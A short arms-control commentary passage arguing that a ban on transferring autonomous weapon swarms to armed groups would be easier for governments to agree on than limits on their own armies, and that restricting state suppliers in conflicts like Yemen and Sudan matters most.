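Governments might agree more easily to ban transfers of autonomous swarms to armed groups than to limit what their own armies may use. Such a ban would do little to weaken the great powers in battle, and each has reason to fear the use of these weapons by groups its enemies support. Governments that already arm such groups, as in Yemen and Sudan, would probably resist even this ban, but restricting those suppliers would matter more than restricting hobby shops.
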